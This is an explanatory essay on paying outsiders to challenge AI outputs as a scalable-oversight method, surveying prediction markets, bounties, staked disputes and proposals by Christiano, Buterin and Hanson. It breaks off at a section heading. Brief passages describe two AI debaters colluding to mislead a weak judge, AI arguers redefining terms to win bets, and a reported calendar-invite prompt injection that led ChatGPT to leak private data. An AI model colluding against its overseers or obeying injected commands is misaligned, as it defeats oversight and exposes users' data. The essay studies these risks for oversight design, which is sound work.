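# Markets and bounties for challenging AI outputs, and the large participants who sustain them

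## What it means to pay outsiders to challenge an AI output

Paying outsiders to challenge AI outputs is a way of supervising AI systems that produce more answers than any trusted person can check. The people responsible for a system offer money to whoever can show that an answer is wrong, and they review only the answers that somebody contests. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research. This field addresses the problem that human supervision is often scarce, or less capable than the system being supervised, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes it.

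Paying outsiders to challenge an AI output always involves three parties. The producer, usually the company that built or runs the AI system, issues the output and is responsible for it. A challenger is anyone who spends effort or money to contest the output. The judge is the person, panel or AI model whose verdict on a contested output settles all bets and payments.

Suppose an AI research assistant publishes 1,000 factual claims, such as the dose of a drug or the year a law took effect. About 20 of them are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Checking a claim competently costs $20, mostly for the checker's time. A judge whom everyone trusts can examine only a few of the claims.

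Checking everything would cost $20,000, or $1,000 for each error found. Checking claims at random would cost just as much per error, since about 49 checks in 50 find nothing. But some outsiders can do much better than random. A pharmacologist might pick out five doses that look odd, check them for $100, and find that one is wrong. The producer doesn't know who this pharmacologist is, which is a good reason to make the offer to everyone.

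### Three ways to pay a challenger

One way is to let her bet on the verdict. Someone opens a market on claim 417, which gives the dose of a drug. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the judge rules the claim wrong and nothing if the judge rules it right. The judge will never reach most of the 1,000 claims, so the simplest rule is to cancel the bets on those and return everyone's money. A market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs is called a prediction market. In finance, the contract is called a binary option. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, gives the example of one that pays $100 if a hurricane makes landfall in Florida before a certain date.

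The pharmacologist finds the error in claim 417 and buys contracts while they cost only 2 cents each. Each contract earns her 98 cents if the judge agrees with her, so 21 would cover the $20 she spent checking that claim, and 103 would cover all five checks. She also needs somebody to sell her the contracts at that price and the judge to review claim 417.

A bounty is simpler because nobody has to take the other side of a bet. The producer, or anyone else who cares, promises $200 to the first person who shows that a claim is wrong. The pharmacologist sends in the correct dose with a source, and the judge agrees. Her five checks cost $100 in total, so she ends up $100 ahead. If all five claims had held up, she would have lost $100.

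Bounties produce no price, and nobody reports a claim they checked and found correct, so a claim with no reports may have had ten careful readers or none. Reporting is also free, so someone who has checked nothing can report all 1,000 claims, leave the judge to find the 20 bad ones, and ask for $4,000.

A staked dispute deals with the free reports by making the challenger risk money. A stake, or bond, is money that a party posts in advance and forfeits if the verdict goes against it. In a staked dispute an answer stands unless someone posts a stake against it within a set time. Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, uses this procedure to decide how its own markets end, and Polymarket's *Resolution* page sets out the steps:

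1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone else then has two hours to post the same amount against it. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. A first dispute leads to a fresh proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote among the holders of a crypto token called UMA.
4. The winner of the vote recovers the bond and takes half of the loser's.

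If the same split applied to the 1,000 claims, with the producer posting a $100 bond on each, a challenger would gain $50 if the judge sided with her and lose $100 otherwise. A dispute would be worth starting only if she thought the judge was more than two-thirds likely to agree. Someone who disputed every claim would win about $1,000 on the 20 bad ones and lose $98,000 on the rest. But $50 wouldn't cover the pharmacologist's five checks either. A producer who wanted her help would have to post more than $200 a claim.

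Outsiders can also challenge a ruling by an AI judge. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a language model first accepts or rejects a piece of evidence and gives its reasons. Traders then have a limited time to stake money against that ruling. An auction decides who may dispute it, and the winner writes a counter-argument. The model then rules again, taking the whole exchange into account. If it reverses its ruling, the challenger recovers the stake and collects a small reward.

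### What a price means

When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 32 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance will buy it, because they expect 40 cents back on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% will sell. The price settles somewhere among the traders' opinions, which is why people read 32 cents as a 32% chance. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives this reading some theoretical support. It shows that across a broad class of models, the price is usually close to the traders' average belief, though how close depends on how much the traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs differ.

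In practice a contract has two prices, one that buyers offer and one that sellers ask. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a contract on Kalshi, the first prediction market to hold a US federal licence, about whether inflation in April 2025 would come in above 0.3%. Six days before the announcement, a "yes" contract cost 32 cents and a "no" contract cost 72. Those add up to more than a dollar because buyers of "yes" were offering only 28 cents while sellers wanted 32. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), analysts usually take the middle of that gap as the probability, which here is 30%.

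Very low prices should be interpreted with care, and a list of claims with a 2% error rate will have mostly very low prices. Kalshi contracts trade in whole cents, so a claim with a 2% chance of being wrong could have the same price as one with a 2.4% chance. Low prices on Kalshi have also greatly overstated the chance of an event. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. If the same bias held for the research assistant's claims, a price of 5 cents on claim 417 might reflect only the ordinary 2% error rate. A claim priced at 60 cents would still be worth the judge's time.

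All this assumes that there is somebody to trade with. On Kalshi one person posts an offer and another accepts it, and the offers to sell that inflation contract at 32 cents came to only $33.60. On claim 417 there might be no offers at all. A market maker, which is a trader or program that always offers to buy and to sell, solves this problem because others need not wait for a counterparty. Hossain and colleagues use a program adapted from a pricing rule by the economist Robin Hanson. It calculates the price from the number of contracts sold so far (and, in their version, the quality of the evidence submitted), and each purchase raises the price. The pharmacologist would start buying at around 2 cents and stop when the price reached her own estimate, perhaps 90 cents, which anyone who looked at claim 417 afterwards would then see. The market maker tends to lose money to people like her. A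 sponsor who expects this loss and accepts it in order to pay others for information is providing a subsidy.

### The verdict and the truth

Bets, bounties and staked disputes all pay out on the judge's ruling, which may be wrong. In *Of arguments and wagers*, an early proposal of this type, Paul Christiano (2020) imagines two experts who argue in front of a busy non-expert called Judy. He writes that the experts are "betting about what Judy will believe, not about the facts on the ground."

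Suppose claim 417 is correct, but a famous textbook prints an older dose and the judge tends to trust the textbook. A trader who knows this and puts the chance of a "wrong" ruling at 70% should buy at any price below 70 cents, and she makes money if the judge makes that mistake. Or suppose claim 418 is wrong for a reason the judge won't be able to follow. A challenger who discovers this has no financial reason to mention it, and in a staked dispute she would probably lose $100 by doing so.

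Hossain and colleagues model a trader's belief about the underlying event separately from the trader's belief about how the market will resolve. In an ordinary market, such as one on an election, the two beliefs coincide because a trader can't change the result. They differ when the market resolves based on evidence that the traders supply.

Even markets about plain public events can run into this. Polymarket warns users that a market's title only describes the question and that the written rules decide the outcome. In 2025 its traders disputed whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the platform "has no view of reality" and pays according to the outside voting system's decision, even if that decision seems to contradict the market's own description. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna,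 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's method for deciding what is true is open to manipulation.

The gap hardly matters if the judge is nearly always right, but people want these schemes for cases where the judge is weaker than the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) looks at this problem in debate, where two copies of a strong AI model argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Debate works only if true arguments persuade the judge more than false ones do, but people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe. Ideally the judge would start neutral and not know which side the untrusted model favours. That second condition is hard to meet when the producer has published the claim under its own name. A judge who already thinks well of the research assistant may accept claim 417 too readily, and traders who expect this will bet accordingly.

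### Why challengers need to be independent

A challenger is independent if no producer, judge or other challenger controls it. Suppose the only firm with the skill to check the assistant's medical claims gets most of its income from the producer. It finds several errors but keeps quiet, because reporting them would earn a few $200 bounties and might drive away its largest client. The public then sees that a competent firm has read the claims without complaint, which is arguably worse than if nobody had read them.

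Bets can also distort a checker's reports. Hossain and colleagues considered having traders vet one another's evidence and decided against it. A trader who already holds a position wants to approve only evidence that supports it. A trader who plans to trade later would rather approve nothing, because each piece of evidence accepted in Hossain and colleagues' design reduces the remaining profit.

Challengers can also collude. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that on any question more complicated than yes-or-no, the two experts could cooperate to mislead Judy, which is worrying if both are AIs. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one expert argues for the truth, but accepted that it has a problem if both want Judy to believe the same falsehood. He was counting on some experts wanting to argue for the truth because it is the truth.

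Checkers can miss the same errors without colluding. Suppose one checker reviews all 1,000 claims and catches 16 of the 20 errors, or 80%. A second checker who is just as good, but whose misses are unrelated to the first's, should catch about 3 of the remaining 4. A second checker who misses exactly the same errors as the first will catch none of them and will charge another $20,000. Two copies of one AI model are probably closer to the second case, so counting them as two opinions would give a false sense of safety.

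### Thin markets and anchor participants

A market is thin when it has so few traders or so little money that trades are hard to make or the price is not very informative. There is no agreed cut-off. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, which excludes contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, the median contract had $8,982 staked on it, counting both sides. Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations in 2021 averaged about $8,000, which Asterisk calls "too low to be credible". A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of these markets put the chance of German cases passing 35,000 at 3%, and cases did pass that number.

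Claim 417 is much less interesting to bet on than a pandemic. The research assistant would need 1,000 separate small markets, and a trader who spends $20 checking a claim can't recover that money in a market that holds only $10, however wrong the claim is. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* quotes an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which makes the general point that a sophisticated trader won't do a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit. Buterin hopes that AI traders will, because they cost so little to run.

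Another possible remedy is a large party that turns up every time. An anchor participant is a large party that commits in advance to a role others can count on. The term is a working definition; the literature on these schemes has no established name for such a party. It covers four roles, and one organisation can hold several of them:

- A sponsor pays for the scheme. It might set aside $4,000 for twenty bounties of $200, or cover a market maker's losses.
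- A standing counterparty is always willing to take the other side of a bet, so the pharmacologist can buy her contracts on claim 417 the moment she finds the error. A market maker that promises to stay is one of these.
- A standing checker checks outputs whether or not errors turn up. For $2,000 it could go through 100 of the claims, and it would find about two errors.
- A backer of challenges puts up the stake for someone who has the evidence but can't afford to lose $100, or doesn't want to risk it.

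The commitment has to come first because the pharmacologist must decide whether to spend $20 looking into claim 417 before she knows if it is wrong. If she doubts that anyone will trade with her or pay her afterwards, she has little reason to look.

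## Proposals for betting on what a judge would decide

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Of arguments and wagers* in 2014 and posted it to the forum LessWrong in 2020. He intended his proposal for an unusual use, "delegating decision-making to very intelligent machines." Such machines could argue about very complicated questions for as long as necessary, but the human overseeing them would have little time to listen. He wanted a procedure that used very little of the overseer's time, even if it wasted the machines' time. Vitalik Buterin and the economist Robin Hanson have proposed related schemes for dealing with online spam and with errors in the news.

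### Making a disagreement pay for the judge

Christiano describes two experts, Alice and Bob, who want to convince Judy. Before hearing either of them out, Judy asks both to bet on what she will conclude. If one refuses, she can consider the matter settled without hearing their arguments.

If Alice and Bob both accept, their bets can pay for Judy's time. Suppose each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning. Each would pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays $1 if Judy sides with them. Judy sells 300 contracts to each of them for a total of $400, and later pays $300 to the winner. She keeps $100 whichever way she rules, so the fee gives her no reason to favour either side.

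The bets have to grow as the two experts get closer to agreeing. If each of them sees only a 60% chance of winning, Judy makes 20 cents on each pair of contracts instead of 33, so she would have to sell 500 pairs to earn the same $100. In general, if Alice and Bob will pay *a* and *b* for their contracts, Judy earns *a* + *b* − 1 on each pair and must sell *F* / (*a* + *b* − 1) pairs to earn a fee of *F* dollars.

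Small bets would be misleading, because both experts want Judy's attention and will pay a little to get it. Christiano points out that Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believed, if that helped her convince Judy. So Judy keeps raising the stakes. The gap may eventually close, for example with Alice willing to pay up to 80 cents and Bob only 20. Judy can then take 80% as the chance that she would agree with Alice, and skip the argument. If the gap doesn't close, it grows until it covers her time, and she hears the argument. A commenter doubted that odds reached this way would mean anything if one expert were much richer than the other.

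Going to Judy costs the experts money as a pair. In the 60% case, the winner gains $200 and the loser loses $300, a combined loss of $100. They would do better to look up another study or ask a third expert, then bet again using what they learned. Christiano sees this as an advantage of the scheme, because the experts do more of the work and Judy does less.

### Splitting an argument into smaller bets

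Betting on the whole question saves Judy time only when she can skip that question. Christiano expected to save her much more time by letting the experts bet on the parts. Anyone can make a claim at any point in the argument, such as a one-line summary of what a study found. If Bob thinks Alice's summary is misleading, he offers his own, and the two of them bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. Either they agree on odds, which Judy can use in the main argument, or the gap between their odds pays her to look into the disagreement.

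His example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America, which Judy knows nothing about. Suppose both experts know the facts and Bob wants to mislead her. They first divide the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico, and Alice challenges whichever figure Bob has inflated. They split that figure again into trees east and west of the Mississippi, and so on. If Bob keeps betting on his lie, they end up disagreeing about how many trees are on one hill, which Judy can settle without expertise.

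Judy has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start. In Christiano's example, Bob asserts that a certain algorithm is "efficient". Bob can't win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless Judy would have taken it that way to begin with. This rule seems important for arguments between AI systems, which could otherwise win many bets by redefining their terms afterward.

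Judy can give the experts "attention points" to bet instead of dollars, each worth perhaps one minute of her time. An expert who runs out can make no more claims. Christiano suggests that with *N* similar claims, the stake on each should be at most 1/√*N* of the total pool. With 100 claims and a pool of 600 minutes, the limit is 60 minutes a claim. Luck over 100 even bets typically adds up to about ten times a single stake, so with larger stakes an honest expert could run out of points through bad luck alone. Even with the limit, the experts could stake a total of 6,000 minutes of Judy's time when she had agreed to spend only 600. If each claim rests on further claims that the experts can also bet on, that ratio can grow exponentially.

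Christiano left much unresolved, including how Judy would know in advance how long a dispute will take her. He suggests that she might guess or have the experts bet on that too. The tree example also suits the scheme unusually well because counts add up, so a lie about the total must show up in at least one of the parts. It's much less clear that a disagreement about whether a medical study was well designed will always lead down to something as easy to check as the number of trees on a hill.

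### Betting on a moderator

Online moderation also has too few judges, though the stakes are much lower. Buterin (2015), in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About*, imagined a version of Reddit, the discussion site, where votes on a comment are bets. The person who posts a comment must place the first bet, that the comment is good. Other users' votes then move its price, and the site displays high-priced comments more prominently. About 1% of comments go to a panel, whose verdict settles the bets on them. Buterin credits many of the ideas to Vlad Zamfir.

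The following year, Christiano suggested a similar system, often called virtual moderation, that replaces the bets with machine learning. Trusted moderators judge a small share of comments carefully, and a program learns to predict their verdicts, mainly from how individual users voted. In *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, Dai (2016) proposed joining the two systems. The program would set the opening odds, people who spotted a mistake could bet against it, and moderators would review the comments with the most disagreement.

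Christiano replied that the program needs no special role, because an algorithm can be one of the traders. Another commenter pointed out that somebody still has to give the algorithm money. Christiano also thought there was no theoretical minimum on how often the moderator must rule. Some rulings are necessary so that bettors can learn what the moderator thinks, and so that money moves from bad predictors to good ones. But he accepted that informative bets cost something to make, and that someone has to pay for them.

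Buterin returned to the idea in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), where a moderator called Doug has time to inspect perhaps fewer than 0.01% of posts. Every upvote is an offer to bet, at even odds, that Doug would accept the post, and every downvote is an offer to bet that he would reject it. Suppose users put 40 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, on the upvote side and 30 on the downvote side. Only 30 can find a match. The system spreads the shortfall evenly, so each upvoter risks 30/40, or 0.75, of every unit they put in:

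| | Doug accepts the post | Doug rejects the post | Doug never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvoter who put in 1 unit | gains 0.75 | loses 0.75 | gets 1 back |
| Downvoter who put in 1 unit | loses 1 | gains 1 | gets 1 back |

Readers don't have to wait for Doug, because their software can hide any post with more money bet against it than for it. In this case, it would show the post.

Even odds make voting simple but discard information. A user who gives a post a 45% chance of acceptance casts the same downvote as one who gives it 2%. That is fine for obvious spam, but it would work badly for the research assistant's 1,000 claims. A pharmacologist who thought claim 417 had a 30% chance of being wrong would have no reason to bet against it, even though that is fifteen times the normal rate and well worth a judge's attention.

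The refunds also make the average reward tiny. If Doug judges one post in 10,000 at random, a downvoter who is certain to be right and whose $100 bet is fully matched earns one cent on average. Buterin mentions an alternative in which Doug is more likely to look at a post the more money is bet on it. That would help, because a large disagreement would then be likely to get a ruling.

Buterin limits the scheme to posts that are clearly spam, scams or otherwise malicious. He writes that a vote on more subjective matters should measure what the community thinks, while votes in this scheme measure what the community expects a moderator to think. He also worries that Doug could bet on his own verdicts. He proposes replacing Doug with a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through software on a blockchain, because the public can more easily believe that a large group isn't coordinating to cheat.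 Christiano had found this same problem, of people profiting from influence over moderators, harder to answer than plain manipulation of the odds.

### Why some spam has to get through

A reader of the 2018 post asked why anyone would ever upvote obvious spam. If nobody does, the people who downvote it have no one to win money from. Buterin answered that spammers would upvote their own posts to keep them visible for longer. He conceded that a success rate of literally zero for manipulators is "definitely not a Nash equilibrium", a state in which no one can gain by changing only their own strategy. If manipulation never worked, spammers would stop betting, downvoters would earn nothing and leave, and manipulation would work again. The scheme can be stable only if a little spam succeeds and the spammers' losing bets pay everyone else to keep watch.

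An outside sponsor could add money to each market so that catching spam always paid something. Buterin rejected this for his scheme because a spammer could post rubbish, downvote it from another account, and collect the sponsor's money. A market on AI outputs would be vulnerable to the same trick if bettors could also cause the errors.

One operator tried the idea on r/ethtrader, a Reddit forum for ether traders. When bets turned against a post, the software started a one-hour countdown and then removed the post unless the bets swung back. In a reply to Buterin's post, the operator said that the main problem he foresaw was "the incentive to open the market in the first place." Most of the posts that people would bet against were plain spam, so the vast majority of those bets would go unopposed and win nothing, but each one still cost a transaction fee. He suggested a pool of money to compensate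 the people who placed them. He gave no figures for posts, bettors or accuracy, so this is a practitioner's impression and not much of a test, but it matches what Buterin's reasoning predicts.

Buterin suggested moving the first bet off the blockchain. A user would sign a message offering to bet 50 cents that a post is invalid, and a transaction would happen only if somebody took the offer. Readers' software would factor unanswered offers into which posts it shows. This removes most of the cost of reporting spam but adds no reward, so a user whose offers are never taken earns nothing.

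### Models as predictors, people as judges

Buterin's later versions rely more on AI. *Vitalik on AI and crypto*, a 2024 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him on very small markets where humans respond only after both sides have escalated to large sums. He argued that if markets worked at that scale, people could use them to ask whether an account belongs to Elon Musk or whether a freelancer's work is acceptable. In a 2025 essay, he described AI as the engine in this arrangement and humans as the steering wheel.

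Buterin had a security reason for keeping people involved. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), he was responding to Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, whose demonstration suggested that a calendar invitation with hidden commands could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. Buterin argued that if one AI system handed out money, people would hide instructions to it everywhere they could. He preferred an open market where anyone can contribute a model, anyone can check the models, and a human jury can evaluate them.

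One such proposal is called distilled human judgment. The LessWrong post *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* explains it with a teacher who can grade only 100 of her 1,000 assignments. Many AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher on her 100 provides the grades for the rest. The people who enter the models don't know which assignments she graded, so they have to try hard on all of them.

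This is close to Christiano's virtual moderation, with a contest added to find the best predictor. It also needs no opponent, because each model is scored against the teacher's grades and nobody has to bet on the wrong answer. Rare errors are a difficulty, though. If a judge checked a random 100 of the research assistant's 1,000 claims, she would find about two errors. A useless model that approved every claim would then agree with her about 98 times, and the contest could pick it over a model that caught both errors but raised three false alarms, which would agree with her 97 times. The contest would need to weight the errors heavily, or the judge would need to check claims that are more likely to be wrong.

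Collecting the human judgements takes work too. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes a tool that a team built between October and December 2025 to collect jurors' judgements for deep funding, a scheme that uses them to divide money among software projects. Jurors first picked the three projects they thought most valuable, then received seven random ones, any of which they could swap. The team chose this over showing them random pairs straight away. Picking a top three implies many comparisons at once, and it gave the team the most data about the projects that would receive the most money.

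### Raising the judge's fee with a gamble

Buterin's 2018 post doesn't explain how Doug earns a living. Hanson deals with this in detail in *News Error Markets*, a blog post from 2025 or early 2026. He wants readers of a news story to see how likely each claim is to be wrong. By his estimate, about 1–2% of the claims in news articles are errors. A claim's text might turn pink if traders put its chance of error above 5%, red above 25%, and green below 0.1%. The price behind the colour comes from a market, which works as follows:

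1. Someone pays a fee to open a market on whether a particular type of judge would rule the claim wrong. The fee pays for an automated market maker, which starts out thin, and the payer may receive a share of later trading fees. The news outlet might subsidise this.
2. A first round of judging, which Hanson calls triage, takes a quick look at the claim. The judge may declare that this type of judging can't settle it. More often the judge sets a date and a fee for a proper review.
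3. When the date arrives, a tax on everything the traders hold pays the fee, up to a maximum percentage.
4. If the maximum tax wouldn't raise enough, all the traders' holdings go into a gamble, along with most of the market maker's. They either grow enough to cover the fee or fall to zero.

Suppose traders hold $1,000 in a market on claim 417, the maximum tax is 5%, and a proper review costs $500. The tax would raise only $50, so the holdings are entered in a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of multiplying them by ten. If the traders win, they have $10,000, the 5% tax pays the judge's $500, and the remaining $9,500 stays in the bets. If they lose, they lose everything they held in the market. The market then restarts with a small market maker at the price just before the lottery, which preserves the information in that price.

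Hanson doesn't specify who would take the other side of the lottery. A platform with many such markets could pool them. For every ten like this one, it would take the $1,000 from each of nine markets and add it to the tenth.

Hanson's gamble fixes the weakness in Buterin's refunds, which is that they shrink a trader's average reward. Suppose that in both schemes the judge sees only one case in ten. Under refunds, a trader who would make $100 from a correct bet makes it only one time in ten, for an average of $10. Under Hanson's gamble, her contracts multiply by ten in the one case that the judge sees, so her average reward stays close to $100. But nine times out of ten she loses her whole stake even though she was right. A fund with small bets on thousands of claims could absorb those losses, but the pharmacologist, who has one good idea about one drug, might well stay out.

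Hanson lets traders bet that a claim can't be judged, and pays them if it turns out that it can't. Verifact Markets, a start-up that takes bets on disputed facts about the past, has a cruder approach. Its betting pools can expire if the company decides that there is too little evidence either way, according to a *Wired* report quoted in *A Betting Market for Conspiracy Theories* (Heer, 2026). Heer thinks the venture is idiotic, partly because people who bet that the Moon landing was fake won't accept a ruling against them. Their refusal wouldn't matter much for Hanson's purpose of informing other readers, but it does limit a market's ability to end an argument.

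Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* proposes another way around the problem, in which evidence markets pay traders for doing the judge's research as well as for their forecasts. The judge must still be able to assess the research they supply.

A commenter on Hanson's post raised the more basic objection that most news is storytelling, and that a story can mislead readers even when every name, date and number in it is right. An AI system's answer can mislead in the same way by leaving out the one study that matters, and a market on individual claims would still show every claim in it as accurate.

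### Making the author bet first

All these schemes are simpler if the author of a claim has to bet on it. Buterin's 2015 design requires this as the first bet, and he noted there that a security deposit and a prediction market are nearly the same thing. A deposit is a bet that one party must make, and a market also lets others bet against it or add to it. He suggested the author's bet again in 2018 as an option, with each author betting perhaps 50 cents on their own post.

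Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, built a full proposal around the idea. It is a staked dispute in which the author posts a "veracity bond", a challenger posts an equal counter-bond along with evidence, and a jury with an odd number of members decides by majority. The loser's bond, β, goes to three recipients:

β = winner's share + jurors' pay + operator's share

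The winner also gets their own bond back. If several people want to challenge, they take turns in a random order until one wins or the challenge period ends. The random order should make it harder for a rich challenger to block the queue.

The proposal doesn't specify how to divide the bond, and the division matters a great deal. Suppose the bond is $100, and the winner gets half, the jurors 40% and the operator 10%. Barbosa and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of all potential jurors were colluding, they would have less than a 0.2% chance of controlling the verdict of a 21-person jury. But 21 jurors sharing $40 would get about $1.90 each for studying the evidence and writing up their reasons. To pay each juror $20, the cost of a competent check in the drug-dose example, the bond would have to be $1,050. An AI company that posted that bond on all 1,000 claims would tie up just over $1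 million, though it would get most of the money back.

The jurors also have to post small bonds, which they forfeit if they don't turn up or if other users rate their work poorly. Hardly anyone checks the users who give those ratings. Barbosa and colleagues present the proposal as exploratory. Its claim that money would attract enough challengers and jurors is a hypothesis, and they think the scheme would have to be built into existing platforms to succeed.

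If nobody challenges the content, the author gets the whole bond back. Barbosa and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a challenge as proof that the content is right. Content may go unchallenged because it is obviously true, because it is too dull for anyone to bother with, or because the people who could spot an error haven't seen it yet.

Hanson had earlier suggested a simpler bond in *News Accuracy Bonds*. It works like a bounty on errors in an article, with an independent organisation as the judge. He also described a way to get prices for many articles at little cost. Traders would bet on whether each article would lose a very large bond if it had one. Then, a week after publication, a random draw would attach such a bond to perhaps one article in a thousand. Hanson set the markets aside because they faced legal barriers that bonds alone didn't.

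### Who opens the market and who pays

The four main designs differ most in where the money comes from:

| Design | Who opens the market | Who pays the judge | If nobody takes the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's wagers | Either expert, by making a claim | Both experts, through the gap in their odds | Judy treats the matter as settled |
| Buterin's 2018 market | The first user to vote on a post | Not specified | Nobody wins or loses money, but the votes still decide whether readers see the post |
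| Hanson's error market | Anyone who pays the opening fee | The traders, through the tax and the gamble | The market maker trades with whoever comes |
| Barbosa and colleagues' veracity bond | The author, by posting a bond | The loser | The author gets the bond back |

In the first two designs, all the money comes from people who disagree. This saves the judge's time, but someone who finds an error that everyone recognises earns nothing. If the pharmacologist reports that claim 417 is off by a factor of ten and nobody will bet against her, she can't recover the $20 she spent on checking. With Hanson's opening fee or a veracity bond, somebody puts up money before anyone knows whether the claim is wrong, so she can be paid even if nobody defends the claim.

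The producer of an AI output is the obvious party to put up that money, since it is easy to identify and earns money from the answers. But producers might not volunteer. Hanson observes that news publishers could have offered bonds on their stories for centuries and that very few ever have. He thinks this is because readers don't care much about accuracy, though he hopes they might at least come to see such markets as prestigious. People who rely on an AI system for drug doses presumably care more about accuracy than newspaper readers do, but they would still have to notice which producers offer bonds and choose those producers.

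## Why few traders come, and what a subsidy buys

Without a sponsor's money, a market on claim 417 should attract almost no traders. Economists studying ordinary financial markets explained why in the early 1980s. Their arguments also show what a sponsor has to pay for, and Robin Hanson's market maker limits the total cost.

### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Suppose a trader offers to sell contracts on claim 417 at 2 cents each, and the pharmacologist wants to buy 500. Hardly anyone needs insurance against a wrong drug dose in a list of claims, and few people would bet on one for fun. Her interest is therefore evidence that the claim is wrong, and the trader should withdraw his offer.

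Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version of this, now known as the no-trade theorem. It shows that private information gives nobody a reason to trade if certain conditions hold. The traders must not enjoy risk, must have already made every trade worth making for other reasons (such as insurance), and must agree on how to interpret new information. It must also be common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

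Their example has two traders, here called Ann and Ben, who consider an even bet. Ben pays Ann $1 if some event happens, and she pays him $1 if it doesn't. One of five signals occurs, and each trader learns only roughly which one:

| Signal | Chance of this signal and the event | Chance of this signal and no event | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
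| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely. If they are naive, both accept.

But Ann can think about what Ben would do if the signal were 4. He would know only that it was 4 or 5. He would know that Ann refuses the bet at 5, because she would see that the event was unlikely. So if she accepted, he could infer that the signal was 4, where he would probably lose, and he would refuse. If Ben accepts, then, Ann can rule out 4 and infer that the signal is 3, where the odds are even, and she turns the bet down if she dislikes risk at all. Ben can reason the same way. Milgrom and Stokey report that a colleague called the result the Groucho Marx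 Theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him.

Real people do bet against each other. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, suggests they may be irrational or want to show off their expertise, as in a bar bet. He doubts that new markets can attract much more of this betting without taking it from existing ones. Claims about drug doses would face tough competition from sport, which Gensyn puts at roughly 80% of Kalshi's trading volume in early 2026.

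Even irrational traders have to find each other. *Issues In Information Market Design* points out that a trader won't bother to post an offer that is unlikely to be taken up soon. Suppose someone offers to sell contracts on claim 417 at 3 cents. If a drug regulator publishes a correction while the offer is open, buyers will take it and the seller will lose money. The seller gains nothing if the regulator confirms the dose instead, because nobody will take the offer.

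### Why nobody pays to check

If some trading does occur, and prices quickly reflect whatever the traders know, it isn't clear why anyone would spend $20 to learn something new.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), studied this with a model in which traders can either pay to learn about an asset's likely return or look at the price for free. If the price revealed everything, any trader who was paying could stop and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing and it would be worth paying again. So when information is costly, no stable market can have fully informative prices.

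The market in their model survives because of noise, meaning random changes in supply that hide the informed traders' buying. The price then reveals only part of what the informed traders know, which leaves them some profit. Their equation for the part it misses is:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the information for sale, *c* is the cost of that information, *n* is its quality, and *a* is how much traders dislike risk. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, the price leaves out about 11% of the information. Doubling the cost raises this to 22%.

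The amount of noise isn't in the equation. More noise attracts more informed traders, until the price is exactly as informative as before. But trading falls toward zero as the noise does. Claim 417 would have very little noise, because hardly anyone would buy its contracts for unrelated reasons. If the pharmacologist's first few purchases convince everyone that she has found an error, the price will jump before she has made back her $20.

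### Why a dealer would rather not sell to her

A dealer who always offered to buy and sell would at least spare her the search for a counterparty. But the dealer has the same problem as the trader who offered contracts at 2 cents. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who has no costs and aims only to break even. The dealer loses money to customers who know more, and has to recover it from everyone else through a gap between the buying and selling prices.

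From here on, the figures for claim 417 are original calculations using the published models. Suppose some of the dealer's visitors know what the judge will say, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. To break even, the dealer must set a price equal to the probability that the claim is wrong given that a visitor wants to buy. That price is 2.4 cents if 10% of visitors are informed, 5.8 cents if half are, and 28 cents if 90% are. If every visitor is informed, the dealer must charge the full dollar, and nobody can profit by buying.

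In practice the uninformed visitors would leave long before that. Glosten and Milgrom show that a market can shut down completely when the informed traders are too numerous or know too much. It then tends to stay shut, because their information would have come out through trading. They suggest that everyone could be better off if the dealer had to accept losses on some trades and could recover them on others. On claim 417 the dealer has hardly anyone to recover losses from, so a sponsor has to bear them.

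### A market maker with a limited loss

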